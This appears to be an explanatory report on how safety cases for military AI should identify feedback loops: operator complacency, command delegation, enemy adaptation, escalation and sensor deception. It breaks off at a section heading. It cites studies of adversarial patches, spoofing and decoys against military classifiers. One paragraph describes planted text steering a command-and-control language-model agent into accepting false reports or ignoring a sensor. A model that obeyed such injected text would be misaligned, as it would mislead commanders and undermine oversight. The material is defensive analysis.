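# Feedback loops in military AI and how a safety case should state which ones it covers

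## What a safety case is and what a feedback loop is

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, suggest targets, draft plans and steer uncrewed aircraft. Before such a system enters service, somebody has to show that it is safe enough for the job. In British defence, they usually do this with a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

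The setting in which a military AI system is used rarely stays as the testers found it. Enemies study the system and learn to deceive it. Operators check it less after seeing it get things right, and their commanders give it more decisions. Rival states build their own versions, and in a crisis another government may react to what the system has done. These reactions can change the system's inputs or how people use it, which creates a feedback loop. If a safety case omits a loop without stating the omission, it can still look sound long after its claims have stopped being true.

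### The safety case

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023), which British defence contractors follow, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to be sound, convincing and easy to follow, and it has to show that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. A system is safe if it is free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, which means death or injury to Ministry workers or members of the public. The standard covers poor performance only where it puts people at risk.

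An invented example shows the parts of a safety case. A drone carries a camera and an image classifier, a program that labels each vehicle in view as military or civilian. An operator looks at every "military" label before passing it to an artillery unit. The *claim*, the statement the case is meant to support, is that the classifier and operator together will mistake fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. The *evidence*, the observed result, is that in a trial they misjudged three of 10,000 civilian vehicles, which is few enough to put the true rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The *argument*, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, is that the trial rate should carry over because the trial traffic resembled traffic in the intended theatre and the operators checked as carefully as operators in service will.

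Three more terms define the limits of that reasoning. *Context* is the background needed to interpret the claim, here artillery support with one trained operator per drone. An *assumption* is something the argument needs but nobody has demonstrated, for instance that enemy troops will keep travelling in vehicles that look military. The *operating envelope* is the stated set of conditions under which the claim holds, such as daylight, clear air and open farmland. Standards also call it the operational design domain.

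The trial's record of three mistakes in 10,000 will remain true, but the weak point is the assumption that the same rate will hold in service. Suppose the artillery does well, and enemy troops respond by moving in ordinary vans. Operators then start to treat vans as suspect, and more civilians in vans end up on the target list. Neither the camera nor the classifier has failed, but the assumption no longer holds because the system's success changed how enemy troops and operators behave.

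Several requirements in the standard are already relevant to cases like this. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to do engineering work that can uncover counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim, and it lists changes in the operating environment as one source. Contractors must also consider the undesired effects of normal functions, because a function that is harmless in one context can be hazardous in another. The safety case includes people and procedures as well as equipment. However, the Ministry defines the operating environment as the conditions around a system "at any given moment", so a safety case can describe those conditions accurately and still leave out how using the system will change them. Doctrine, the rules for how forces fight with the system, may also fall outside the contract and remain the Ministry's responsibility, depending on the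 agreed scope of analysis. A contractor's safety case can therefore cover everything within its scope without addressing commanders who later change how they use the system.

### Which military systems

Weapons that select targets are the most familiar kind. An operator launches the weapon or sets its task, and its onboard software chooses what to strike. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement.

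A decision-support system recommends targets, plans or actions, and a person approves them. According to the same commentary, the American and Israeli militaries are using AI to identify and select targets in the Iran war, and an algorithm reportedly picked out a school that a US strike then hit. The data were allegedly out of date, and the people reviewing the target missed the error. These facts are disputed, but if the account is right, human approval did not prevent the strike on the school.

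Software agents in command and control are newer. An agent is a program that is given a goal and works towards it in steps, such as redirecting a drone, requesting a sensor feed or revising the plan, without a person approving each one. The nearest public example is software on which such agents could run. The Ministry of Defence press release *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* describes it as joining all the sensors, autonomous platforms and data feeds of the UK Commando Force into a single system.

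All of these fall under Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Its examples of AI in scope include object recognition for surveillance, learning algorithms in command and control, and tools that allocate tasks or develop courses of action.

### Feedback, delay and gain

A feedback loop is a chain of effects through which a system's output changes its own later inputs or conditions of use. In a *reinforcing* loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction. The drone operator finds the classifier right fifty times in a row and looks less closely at the next label. She then misses some of its mistakes, so she hears of fewer and looks even less closely. A *balancing* loop counteracts the initial change. For example, after a wrongful strike makes the news, operators check every label twice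 for some weeks.

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in controlling an individual action, which is a different sense of "loop". That person is often also part of a feedback loop, as the operator above is, and her presence does not break that feedback loop.

Two quantities describe a loop well enough for most purposes. The *delay* is the time that one trip round it takes. The *loop gain*, written g, is the size of a disturbance after one trip relative to its size at the start. Call the first disturbance d, and suppose that the gain is constant and that nobody undoes the earlier effects. The first trip adds gd, the next adds g²d, and the total is

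d + gd + g²d + g³d + … = d/(1 − g), for g between 0 and 1.

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the original disturbance, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, each trip around the loop adds another d, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each addition is larger than the one before. A balancing loop has a negative gain, and the same formula holds down to −1, so a gain of −0.5 shrinks the disturbance to two-thirds of its original size. Below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, as when operators swing between trusting everything and trusting nothing.

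In the drone example, suppose a change in enemy vehicles causes one extra mistake per 10,000, on top of the three in the trial. The claim requires fewer than ten. With a gain of 0.5, the extra mistakes settle at two, so the total is five and the claim is still true. With a gain of 0.9, they settle at ten, which brings the total to thirteen and makes the claim false.

It is hard to tell those two situations apart by testing. If one trip takes a week, then after two weeks there are 1.75 extra mistakes per 10,000 vehicles in the mild loop and 2.71 in the severe one. That difference, about one vehicle in 10,000, is too small for an ordinary trial to detect. The mild loop gets within a tenth of its final size after three trips, while the severe loop needs 21, or about five months.

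Small errors in estimating the gain, g, also matter a great deal when g is close to 1. An analyst who can only place g between 0.8 and 0.95 can only say that the multiplier is between 5 and 20.

Real gains are not constant. An operator can at most stop checking altogether, and an enemy has a limited number of decoys. Growth that is endless in the formula will therefore reach a limit in practice, but people may die well before it does. The formula is best used as a rough test of whether a loop could matter, before anyone spends money on measuring it.

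### Five loops

The loops that matter for military AI fall into five groups, according to who or what carries the change back.

| Loop | What comes back to the system | Usual time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | False signals from an enemy who has seen how the system reacts (spoofing), and the system's own past outputs, stored as if they were observations | Seconds to hours for live deception; weeks to months through stored data |
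| Operator | Experience of the system's accuracy, which sets how closely people check it and how well they keep up their own skill | Days to months |
| Command | Time saved and a record of approvals, which lead commanders to delegate more and allow less time for each decision | Weeks to years |
| Adversary | Countermeasures, and rival systems modelled on this one | Weeks to months for countermeasures; years for imitation |
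| Crisis | Another state's response to an alert, movement or strike that AI prompted, which then registers as a new warning | Minutes to days |

These time scales are order-of-magnitude estimates based on how each loop works, not on measurements. War on the Rocks cites military officers in Gaza who spent 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified. At that pace, one person could review 180 targets in an hour, so an operator could gain the experience that shapes their trust within a single shift.

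At the slower end, *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. It lists adversaries' adaptation as one cause, alongside shifts in the data and in the operational context. Some of those shifts would happen even if no one had fielded the system, so six months is only a rough guide to how long the adversary loop takes.

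In *reciprocal deployment*, which occurs across the adversary and crisis loops, each side's fielding of military AI prompts the other to field more, or to field it with fewer limits. The gain over a full round is the product of the two sides' responses. If one state fields 100 systems, and each side answers every new system on the other side with 0.8 of its own, the gain is 0.64 and the first state ends up with about 278 systems. Restraint on one side can be enough to keep the loop bounded. If one state answers each new system with 1.5 of its own and the other answers with 0.5, the gain is 0.75, which is still below 1.

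Relaxed limits on military AI are harder to count than drones, but they may matter more for safety. The War on the Rocks commentary describes many countries racing to invest in military AI and points out that guardrails could put a force at a disadvantage against opponents that have none. This is a reason to expect pressure to relax limits, but it does not show how strongly any state has responded to another.

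### "Open loop" systems and how their output returns

JSP 936 divides military AI into robotic and autonomous systems, which are typically physical platforms that move, and digital systems, which take in data and give information to a person or another system. Decision-support tools and most agents in command and control are digital systems. The Ministry of Defence describes digital systems as often more "open loop", by which it means that the output does not go directly back into whatever supplies the AI's input.

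This is a fair engineering distinction. When a guided weapon turns, its camera's view changes a fraction of a second later, whereas a program that prints a list of targets has no comparable connection to the satellite that took the pictures. But the footnote excludes only the direct route for feedback, so someone writing a safety case would be wrong to read "open loop" as "no feedback".

In the indirect route, the program recommends a target, an officer approves it, and a unit strikes. The enemy notices which vehicles, buildings or radio habits attract fire and abandons them, or imitates them with decoys. The next satellite images then show a different landscape, partly shaped by the enemy, and the program interprets them using patterns it learned from the old one. A clerk may also have logged the strike as hitting a confirmed military target, recording a guess as a fact. The indirect route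 can also run within headquarters, where each approval that draws no complaint makes the next one quicker.

The same paragraph of the directive covers the first part of this loop. In it, the Ministry warns that plausible but wrong output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. Shortly afterwards, it asks project teams to identify how much the AI influences the operator and to include that in the risk analysis. Both passages cover the effects of the output only up to the operator's decision. A safety case for a targeting tool also has to cover the strike, the enemy's response, and how that response affects what the sensor detects.

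An enemy's countermeasures differ from ordinary changes in the environment, such as weather, because they tend to come faster the more a system is used and the better it works. Monitoring in service helps to catch them. As CSIS notes, JSP 936 requires continuing assurance whenever somebody modifies the model, but in the targeting example nobody has modified it. JSP 936 also requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which an author can choose only after estimating the delay of each loop. A quarterly review could suit imitation by a rival state but would be useless against spoofing.

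Anyone relying on the "open loop" passage should first check for a newer edition. Version 1.1 (November 2024) appears to be the latest public version as of October 2026, but the Ministry has committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a revision may come soon.

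## Drawing the system boundary and listing the loops

A team can choose sensible intervals for monitoring only when it knows which loops it has to watch, and it tends to find only the loops that fit inside its own picture of the system. The first task is therefore to settle what counts as the system and then follow each output outwards, to see whether its effects come back. The author of a safety case can do this in seven steps:

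1. Read the contract to find out what the contractor delivers, what it analyses and where the system meets other systems.
2. Find out who writes the safety case for the system in use, and what that case takes over from the one written for its purchase.
3. List the losses to prevent, and agree with the customer whether they include harm that an enemy or another state brings about.
4. Draw everyone and everything that controls something, with their actions and the feedback they get.
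5. Ask how each action could be unsafe, and trace the causes.
6. Add the commander, the enemy and the rival government, and follow the arrows until they return.
7. Enter each loop in a table, with a named owner.

### An airfield near a disputed border

A fictional example makes the steps easier to follow. An airfield lies 15 kilometres from a disputed border. Military helicopters and transport aircraft use it, and a civilian air ambulance crosses its airspace most days. The army on the other side of the border sends small drones to photograph the airfield and sometimes to attack it.

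A contractor has supplied a counter-drone system with a radar, two cameras and a receiver that picks up drones' radio links. Software combines the detections into tracks, each a record of one moving object. It labels every track hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. For hostile tracks it recommends an engagement, which means either jamming the drone's radio and satellite navigation or firing an interceptor. One operator per shift approves or rejects each recommendation. The airfield commander sets the rules, including which engagements need a second person's agreement. The system logs every engagement, and the contractor retrains the software on the log once a month.

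The radar detects a small drone at about five kilometres. At 30 metres per second, the drone reaches the airfield about 167 seconds later, so everyone involved has less than three minutes to respond.

### What the contract puts inside the boundary

Under Defence Standard 00-056, the boundary is partly a commercial matter. Early in the project, the Ministry of Defence and the contractor negotiate the *scope of supply*, which is what the contractor will deliver, and the *scope of analysis*, which is the depth and coverage of the contractor's safety engineering. A reduced scope of analysis covers only some parts or aspects of the deliverable, such as maintenance. A full scope covers the whole deliverable and its interfaces with other systems. An enhanced scope extends beyond the deliverable, and the contractor does the extra work on behalf of the accountable person, who answers for the risk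 to life.

At the airfield, a reduced scope might stop at the safe handling of interceptors. A full scope would run from the radar to the operator's screen and include the link to air traffic control. Neither would necessarily cover the commander's rules or the enemy's response, so the two parties have to add those to the scope if they want the contractor to analyse them.

An *interface* is a point where the system meets another system or organisation. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record what they assume about each known neighbouring system, including planned ones, and what others may assume about theirs. They must then reconcile any mismatch. Suppose the counter-drone contractor assumes that friendly helicopters always transmit an identifying signal, but the crews switch it off near the border to avoid detection. The system could then recommend firing on a friendly helicopter,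 even though each side's records may be in order. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, has a manual on safety cases for aircraft called *MASSC*. It includes a checklist of operating context that could help identify the helicopter crews' assumptions.

This arrangement works between parties who can talk to each other. The contractor can write down an assumption about the enemy's drone unit, but nobody can ask that unit to confirm it.

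### The acquisition case and the operating case

The Ministry of Defence's purchasing side uses an *acquisition safety case* to decide whether the product is safe enough to accept. The product's users then have to assess safety in their own operational setting. They draw on the acquisition case and, according to the Ministry, may write a separate *operating safety case* if circumstances differ. Because the separate case is optional, an author should check that one exists before assigning anything to it.

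*Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking) divides the safety argument into two claims: that the system is "safe to operate" and that it is "operated safely". The purchasing organisation usually manages the first, and the operator, such as the Royal Navy, manages the second. A short document called a command summary gives the commander the assumptions and limits on safe use.

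Loops can cross from one safety case to the other. Suppose the airfield's acquisition case assumes that two people agree to every engagement at night. After three quiet months, the commander drops the second person to save staff, which makes that assumption false. The operating team records a change to a local order, but nobody tells the contractor.

Inge and colleagues warn that a ship built from safe components can still be unsafe, because safety also depends on how the components work together. They describe dividing a large safety argument into modules, with "contracts" that state what each module needs from the others. Such a contract could include the two-person rule. If the acquisition case lists the rule as a condition that the operating case must meet, a change to the rule visibly breaks the link between the two cases. The contract will not help if the author of the acquisition case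 knows too little about how people use the system to identify the condition. Inge and colleagues report that outside consultants write many safety cases and may get little information about the design or the context of use.

### Whether "risk to life" includes enemy action and escalation

Defence Standard 00-056 deals with death and injury, but that does not settle which deaths and injuries a safety case must address. The Ministry of Defence defines an accident as an event or sequence of events that causes *unintended* harm, and requires contractors to identify hazards from all credible causes within the scope of analysis. How far this reaches depends on the case:

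- **False signals.** The enemy transmits a false identification signal, and the system shoots down a friendly helicopter. The operator did not intend the harm, and the Ministry explicitly requires contractors to consider intentional, unauthorised electronic interactions as a cause.
- **A decoy.** The enemy flies cheap drones along the air ambulance's route until an operator mistakes the ambulance for one of them. A decoy is a physical object, so the clause on electronic interactions does not clearly apply. The general duty to consider credible causes does, if the scope of analysis extends that far.
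- **Escalation.** Jamming spills across the border, the rival government takes it for the start of an attack, and its artillery shells the airfield. The rival intended this harm, and the definition does not specify whose intention counts. The standard appears to have no clause on escalation between states.

Other defence documents set different boundaries. The *ARFF Glossary of Terms* from the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), the Ministry's safety regulator, defines air safety so that it "does not address survivability in a hostile environment". An engineer with an aviation background might assume that the same exclusion applies to the counter-drone system, but 00-056 includes survivability where it creates a risk to life. The safest course is to ask the Ministry about the three cases and record its answers in the scope of analysis.

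### Drawing who controls what

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as a method of finding hazards. It treats accidents as failures of control, in which nobody keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, even if every part is working. The Ministry of Defence allows contractors to use STPA if they still meet the intent of each clause in the standard.

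Older methods usually start with a list of components and the ways each one could fail. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example that such a list would miss, because every component did what its designers intended. During a test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, as programmed, substituted a better-placed missile, which was live.

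In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst identifies the losses, the hazards and the system boundary. A hazard here is a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. At the airfield, one hazard is that the system engages an aircraft that is not hostile, and another is that a hostile drone reaches the airfield without being engaged. Stakeholders decide which losses matter, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document any that they explicitly exclude. An author who leaves out war with the rival state should therefore record that choice at this step.

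The second step is to draw the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive. The first two rows below are roughly what an equipment supplier would draw, and the other four extend the diagram.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Recommends an engagement | Radar, radio and camera data |
| Operator | Approves or rejects it | Camera picture, result on the screen |
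| Airfield commander | Sets rules for second checks and time limits | Engagement reports, complaints |
| Contractor | Retrains the software | Engagement log |
| Enemy drone unit | Chooses routes, drone types and decoys | Which drones come back |
| Rival government | Orders alerts, patrols or strikes | Its own radar, jamming on its side of the border, news reports |

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four kinds of control error, which for the operator's approval would look like this:

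- **Missing:** the operator does not approve an engagement, and a drone hits the fuel store.
- **Wrong:** the operator approves an engagement against the air ambulance.
- **Badly timed:** approval comes so late that the interceptor brings the drone down on the crew tents.
- **Wrong duration:** jamming continues after the drone has crashed, and a helicopter loses its satellite navigation.

The fourth step is to find out why each unsafe action might happen. A common reason is that the controller's *process model*, its working picture of what it controls, no longer matches reality. Suppose the operator approves an engagement against the ambulance because she believes the track is a drone. She believes this because the software labelled it hostile and she barely looked at the camera, since earlier recommendations had been right. The analyst has now traced the cause back to the system's own output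 and identified the operator loop.

### Extending the diagram

The same test finds the loops that run outside the airfield. Jamming brings down drones on the northern route, so the enemy's drone unit sends the next ones from the east, along the air ambulance's usual path. The software then has to tell drones from an ambulance where it has seldom had to do so. The rival government may see a week of jamming as preparation for an attack and send more patrols towards the border, in which case the radar produces more tracks for the software to label.

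A component failure list for the airfield might include a radar power cut, ice on a camera, a wrong label and a missed alert. The entry for the wrong label would probably give an error rate from the trial, but not the reason that rate would rise as the system brings down more drones. The list would leave out the patrols entirely, because a patrol is not a component failure. Leveson and Thomas trace the gap to the practice of analysing components separately, which assumes that feedback loops do not affect them.

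Their advice on boundaries can hide the same loops if an author applies it too literally. They recommend drawing the boundary round the parts that designers have some control over, which leaves out the enemy and the rival government. That is sensible for deciding who must fix what, but the diagram should continue past the boundary and show it as a line. A loop that crosses the line is easy to lose because no single organisation controls all of it.

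Most of the evidence that STPA finds more causes than older methods comes from its developers. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the causes the traditional methods did, and many more. In one worked example, Leveson (2003) judged her STPA analysis more complete than a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through combinations of failures. These claims are plausible for loops, since STPA requires the analyst to draw feedback, but they do not show that an average team will find every loop.

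### What the diagram leaves open

STPA does not produce probabilities, and its developers did not intend it to. Leveson and Thomas argue that calculating the probability of an accident from a chain of failures makes sense only if the failures follow a stable random pattern, and that software and human failures do not. Their claim is slightly too strong for image classifiers. The airfield software has an error rate that a trial can measure if the traffic stays the same, but the loops change the traffic.

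A contractor using STPA must still give the Ministry of Defence an estimate of likelihood, though the Ministry accepts justified qualitative estimates where numerical ones are impracticable. The evidence must come from trials, exercises, service records or simulation. For a public water system, Leveson added system dynamics models, which simulate how quantities build up and feed back over time. Such a model can represent delays and gains that a control diagram leaves out, but someone has to supply the numerical values.

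STPA also has no rule for where to stop adding controllers. For example, a factory makes the enemy's drones, a government backs the factory, and that government has allies. One workable convention is to follow each path until it returns to the system, until the return would take longer than the system's service life, or until nobody on the team can describe how it would return. The last condition is the weakest because it depends on who is on the team. An intelligence officer may know of a return path that software engineers would miss. The safety case should therefore record where each path stopped and why, so that a reviewer can disagree. Safety engineers dispute how far a safety case should reach once the loops are known.

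### The loop register

A *loop register* is a table that lists each loop's path, delay, likely size, owner and observable sign. It can sit beside the hazard log, the running record of hazards and accident sequences that the Ministry of Defence already requires. The airfield's first version might look like this, with invented entries.

| Loop | Path | Delay | Likely size | Owner | Observable sign |
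|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The log records an unconfirmed target as a hostile drone; the contractor retrains on it; the software labels more such tracks hostile | 1 month | Medium | Contractor's data lead | Fewer "hostile" log entries have wreckage or other independent confirmation |
| Operator | Recommendations prove right; the operator checks less, misses errors and hears of fewer | 1–4 weeks | High | Airfield training officer | Operators spend less time on the camera picture and catch fewer planted errors |
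| Command | Approvals draw no complaints; the commander drops second checks; approvals come faster | 2–6 months | Medium | Airfield commander | More engagements go ahead on one person's approval |
| Adversary | The system downs drones on one route; the enemy changes route or drone type; the airfield adjusts and the enemy changes again | 3–8 weeks | High | Intelligence officer | More recovered drones are of types, or flew routes, absent from the trial |
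| Crisis | Jamming alarms the rival government; it sends patrols; more tracks lead to more jamming | Hours to 2 days | Unknown, possibly above 1 | Operational headquarters | Patrols increase in the day after an engagement |

The sizes are bands of loop gain, with "low" below 0.3, "medium" from 0.3 to 0.7, and "high" between 0.7 and 1. The sizes are guesses to show where measurement is most urgent, and writing "unknown" is better than making up a number.

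The sensor row will later need to be split into one row for live deception and one for monthly retraining, because live deception happens much faster and needs a quicker check.

The owner of each row should be someone who can change something in that loop. The contractor's data lead can keep unconfirmed entries out of the training data but has no say over jamming near the border. The intelligence officer cannot stop the enemy from adapting either, but can warn the contractor that the trial data are out of date. If nobody will accept a row, the author has found a gap in responsibility before the system enters service.

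### Common mistakes

One mistake is to draw the boundary around only the equipment. The resulting diagram shows the links between the radar, the software and the screen, but omits any loop that runs outside the airfield. Dobbe describes the same problem in predictive policing, where software forecasts where crime will occur. If police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they make more arrests there, and developers may then retrain the software on the arrest records. Correcting bias inside the software does not break that loop. Dobbe would extend the boundary to include the sources of the data and the setting in which police use the forecasts.

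Another mistake is to treat the operator as a fixed safeguard. Suppose the software wrongly recommends 20 engagements in every 1,000 recommendations, and the operator catches 90 per cent of those errors, so two get through. If her catch rate falls to 60 per cent, eight get through, even though the software has not changed. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, use a thought experiment about an air traffic control tool to show how such a change could start. When the tool repeatedly gives advice that the controller cannot understand in time, she may begin to ignore it, or to follow it anyway. The thought experiment does not measure how often controllers would respond in these ways. They suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

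Authors also treat the enemy's behaviour as fixed when they draw the system boundary. Suppose that in the trial the airfield system missed 2 per cent of high-flying drones and 30 per cent of low-flying ones, and that one drone in ten flew low. The overall miss rate was 4.8 per cent, and an author who assumes the mix will stay the same will use that figure in the safety case. But the enemy can see which drones come back and send more of them low. If eight in ten fly low, the miss rate rises to 24.4 per cent.

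Assuming the worst case is better than assuming the average. Leveson and Thomas give the example of nuclear plant engineers, who cannot control the wind and so assume that it may blow a radioactive release towards a city. The same approach at the airfield would assume that every drone flies low, which gives a miss rate of 30 per cent. But this is the worst case only for the tactics in the trial. Unlike the wind, an enemy can adapt, and one that is still losing seven low-flying drones in ten has good reason to look for a new way past the radar.

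## Sensor and data loops: spoofing, decoys and self-confirming records

The sensor loop has a fast half and a slow half. In the fast half, an enemy that loses seven in ten low-flying drones still learns from each flight and can repeat whatever gets past the airfield's defences. In the slow half, the contractor retrains the software on the engagement log.

The enemy can learn much faster than the defender can test. Suppose the drone unit sends ten low-flying drones and ten high-flying ones, without knowing which kind the airfield system misses more often. At the miss rates from the trial, an average of 3 low-flying drones and 0.2 high-flying ones get through, so twenty flights are usually enough to show which kind to send more of. The airfield's testers had to look for every weakness at once, because they didn't know which one the enemy would try.

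### How an enemy deceives the sensors

Satellite navigation is vulnerable to spoofing because a receiver works out its position from weak radio signals, and a stronger false signal can shift the result. If a spoofed friendly drone reports a position two kilometres from where radar detects it, the software finds no friendly report that matches the radar track and may label the drone hostile. Ship identification has a similar weakness. Many ships broadcast their name, type and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). Reifschneider (2026) points out in *When appearance and motion disagree* that crews enter the name and type by hand, an attacker can transmit nothing, and researchers have documented falsified reports.

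A decoy draws attention or fire to something harmless, while a disguise makes something dangerous look harmless. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked ships with converted fishing boats, and some of their uncrewed boats have carried dummies to make them look crewed. An enemy can combine the two. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warns that an opponent who learns where a classifier goes wrong can flood it with false alarms while making the real threat harder to detect. The warning is about software that detects network intrusions, but the same tactic would work with cheap drones against a radar.

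An enemy can also attack the image-recognition software with an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern computed to make the software miss or mislabel an object. Reifschneider added patches digitally to images of drone boats, rather than painting them on a hull. The patches hid a boat in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts when the attacker knew the detector, or at least the family of models it came from. Against a detector with an unfamiliar design, they succeeded in only 5 to 8 per cent. This drop suggests that keeping a model's design secret may help, though each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so small differences mean little.

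It is less clear how much secrecy protects a military system. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, says that attacks needing full access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed systems, but that an attacker can develop an attack on a more accessible model and use it on the real target. Feldman and colleagues saw this as a risk of building weapons on public models, because an enemy can download the same model, and adapting it for military use changes only a small part of the network.

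Printed patches can also work in the physical world. In a test reported in *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on defending aerial detectors, a patch reduced an undefended detector's confidence that it had found a car to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An enemy can also attack a language-model agent by planting text for it to read. An agent that updates a commander's picture of the battle might search message traffic, reports and public web pages. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that a language model can act on retrieved text as an instruction instead of treating it only as information. A planted sentence could therefore lead an agent to accept a false report or stop consulting a good sensor. Checking the text's format does not solve this, because a harmful sentence can be well formed. Richard and colleagues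 drew on earlier research into language-model software and did not measure how often planted text would succeed against a military agent.

### What 3,000 clean tracks show

Suppose the airfield's testers run 3,000 harmless tracks through the software, including birds, friendly helicopters and the air ambulance, and it labels none of them hostile. If the true false-alert rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest rate that still gives a clean run 5 per cent of the time comes from

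(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

If the false-alert rate were above about 0.1 per cent, the testers would have had at least one false alert more than 95 times in 100. They can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below that level. After a test with no false alerts, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of tracks.

The calculation assumes that the tracks are independent. If the 3,000 tracks came from only 30 flights, with 100 from each, tracks from the same flight would tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the testers have 30 independent results, and the limit rises to just under 10 per cent.

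In Reifschneider's patch experiment, none of 420 attempts made the software label a drone boat as a harmless craft. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below 0.7 per cent, but they reused a few dozen images. Counting the roughly 35 images instead of the attempts raises the upper limit to about 8 per cent, and that limit applies only to one way of making patches. Reifschneider does not conclude that relabelling boats is impossible, and cites an earlier study that reported getting cars labelled as buses in over 90 per cent of trials.

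The calculation also assumes that tracks in service come from the same mix as tracks in the test, but an enemy can change that mix. Suppose one harmless track in 10,000 is a particular kind of drifting balloon, and the software labels 30 per cent of those balloons hostile. There is a 74 per cent chance that the 3,000 test tracks include no such balloon, and a 91 per cent chance that no balloon causes a false alert, so the testers would probably never learn of the problem. If the enemy finds it and releases balloons until they make up half of all tracks, the false-alert rate rises to at least 15 per cent, which is 150 times the limit in the safety case.

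The overall rate is a weighted average,

rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where each p is the false-alert rate for one type of object and each w is that type's share of the traffic. Whatever mix the enemy sends, the average cannot exceed the largest p, so the testers need a limit for each type separately. Showing that ten types each stay below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 independent tracks of each, or 30,000 in all, and the result still does not cover an eleventh type that nobody thought of.

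### Sensors that check each other

Testers cannot list every deception in advance, so a second sensor is valuable if the enemy would need a different method to deceive it. Reifschneider tested a defence of this kind for ports. A camera classifies each approaching boat, for example as fishing or recreational, while radar measures how it moves. The system raises an alarm if radar tracks a boat that the camera does not detect, which is meant to expose boats that use patches to hide from the camera. A boat disguised as another class passes that check, so the software also compares its speed and its rate of approach to the port with those of ordinary boats in that class.

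No recorded tracks of drone-boat attacks are publicly available, so Reifschneider took real approaches from a week of US AIS data and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. Some of the simulated boats posed as recreational craft and headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. The closing-rate check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12 per cent.

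An enemy who knows the closing-rate limit can steer to stay below it. A boat doing 20 knots at an angle of 60 degrees to the direct line closes at about 10 knots, under the limit of 10.9 for recreational craft. The closing-rate check flagged 27 per cent of those runs, and neither check flagged the slanting approach when given only that part of the track. Staying under the limit slows the attacker, who needs at least 31 minutes from six miles out. The checks usually flagged a boat that turned directly towards the port in the last mile, but the median warning was half a minute.

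The two checks together also flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches. Among recreational craft, the class that a fast attacker would most plausibly imitate, they flagged 12.3 per cent. A port with 200 recreational approaches a day would have about 25 false alarms a day, and the way operators respond to them starts another feedback loop. These rates could differ in the field because AIS data lack the noise and false echoes of radar, and because Reifschneider assumes that an enemy cannot falsify the radar track and that the software matches each track to the right boat on camera.

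Agreement between two sensors is weak evidence if the enemy can spoof both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) inserted false cars and pedestrians into 400 scenes from a civilian driving dataset. Each false object was a patch in the camera image and a matching cluster of points in the data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The perception software reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5 per cent.

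Khan and Hasan simulated the sensor data and did not build the equipment an attacker would need, which would have to deceive both sensors within tens of milliseconds of each other. It is also unclear how much the agreement between the sensors mattered, because the 85.5 per cent figure does not separate the effect of the false lidar points from that of the matching image, and the detector they used, PointPillars, is primarily a lidar program. The study is good evidence that consistent false data can fool a system that fuses sensors, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen in the field.

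Two cameras that work at different wavelengths can also share a weakness. Infrared cameras pick up engine heat that paint and branches do not fully hide, but *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that newer materials can reduce the infrared contrast. In the physical tests reported in *CDUPatch* (2025), a single patch prevented a car from being detected in either visible or infrared images, although the effect varied with distance, angle and patch size.

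Radar imaging may be harder to deceive. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on software that recognises targets in synthetic-aperture radar images, which are built from radar echoes, though unpublished military work may have gone further. For any pair of sensors, whoever writes a safety case should ask whether one object or transmitter could deceive both, and then have the pair tested together. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, makes the same recommendation.

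### Training on known deceptions

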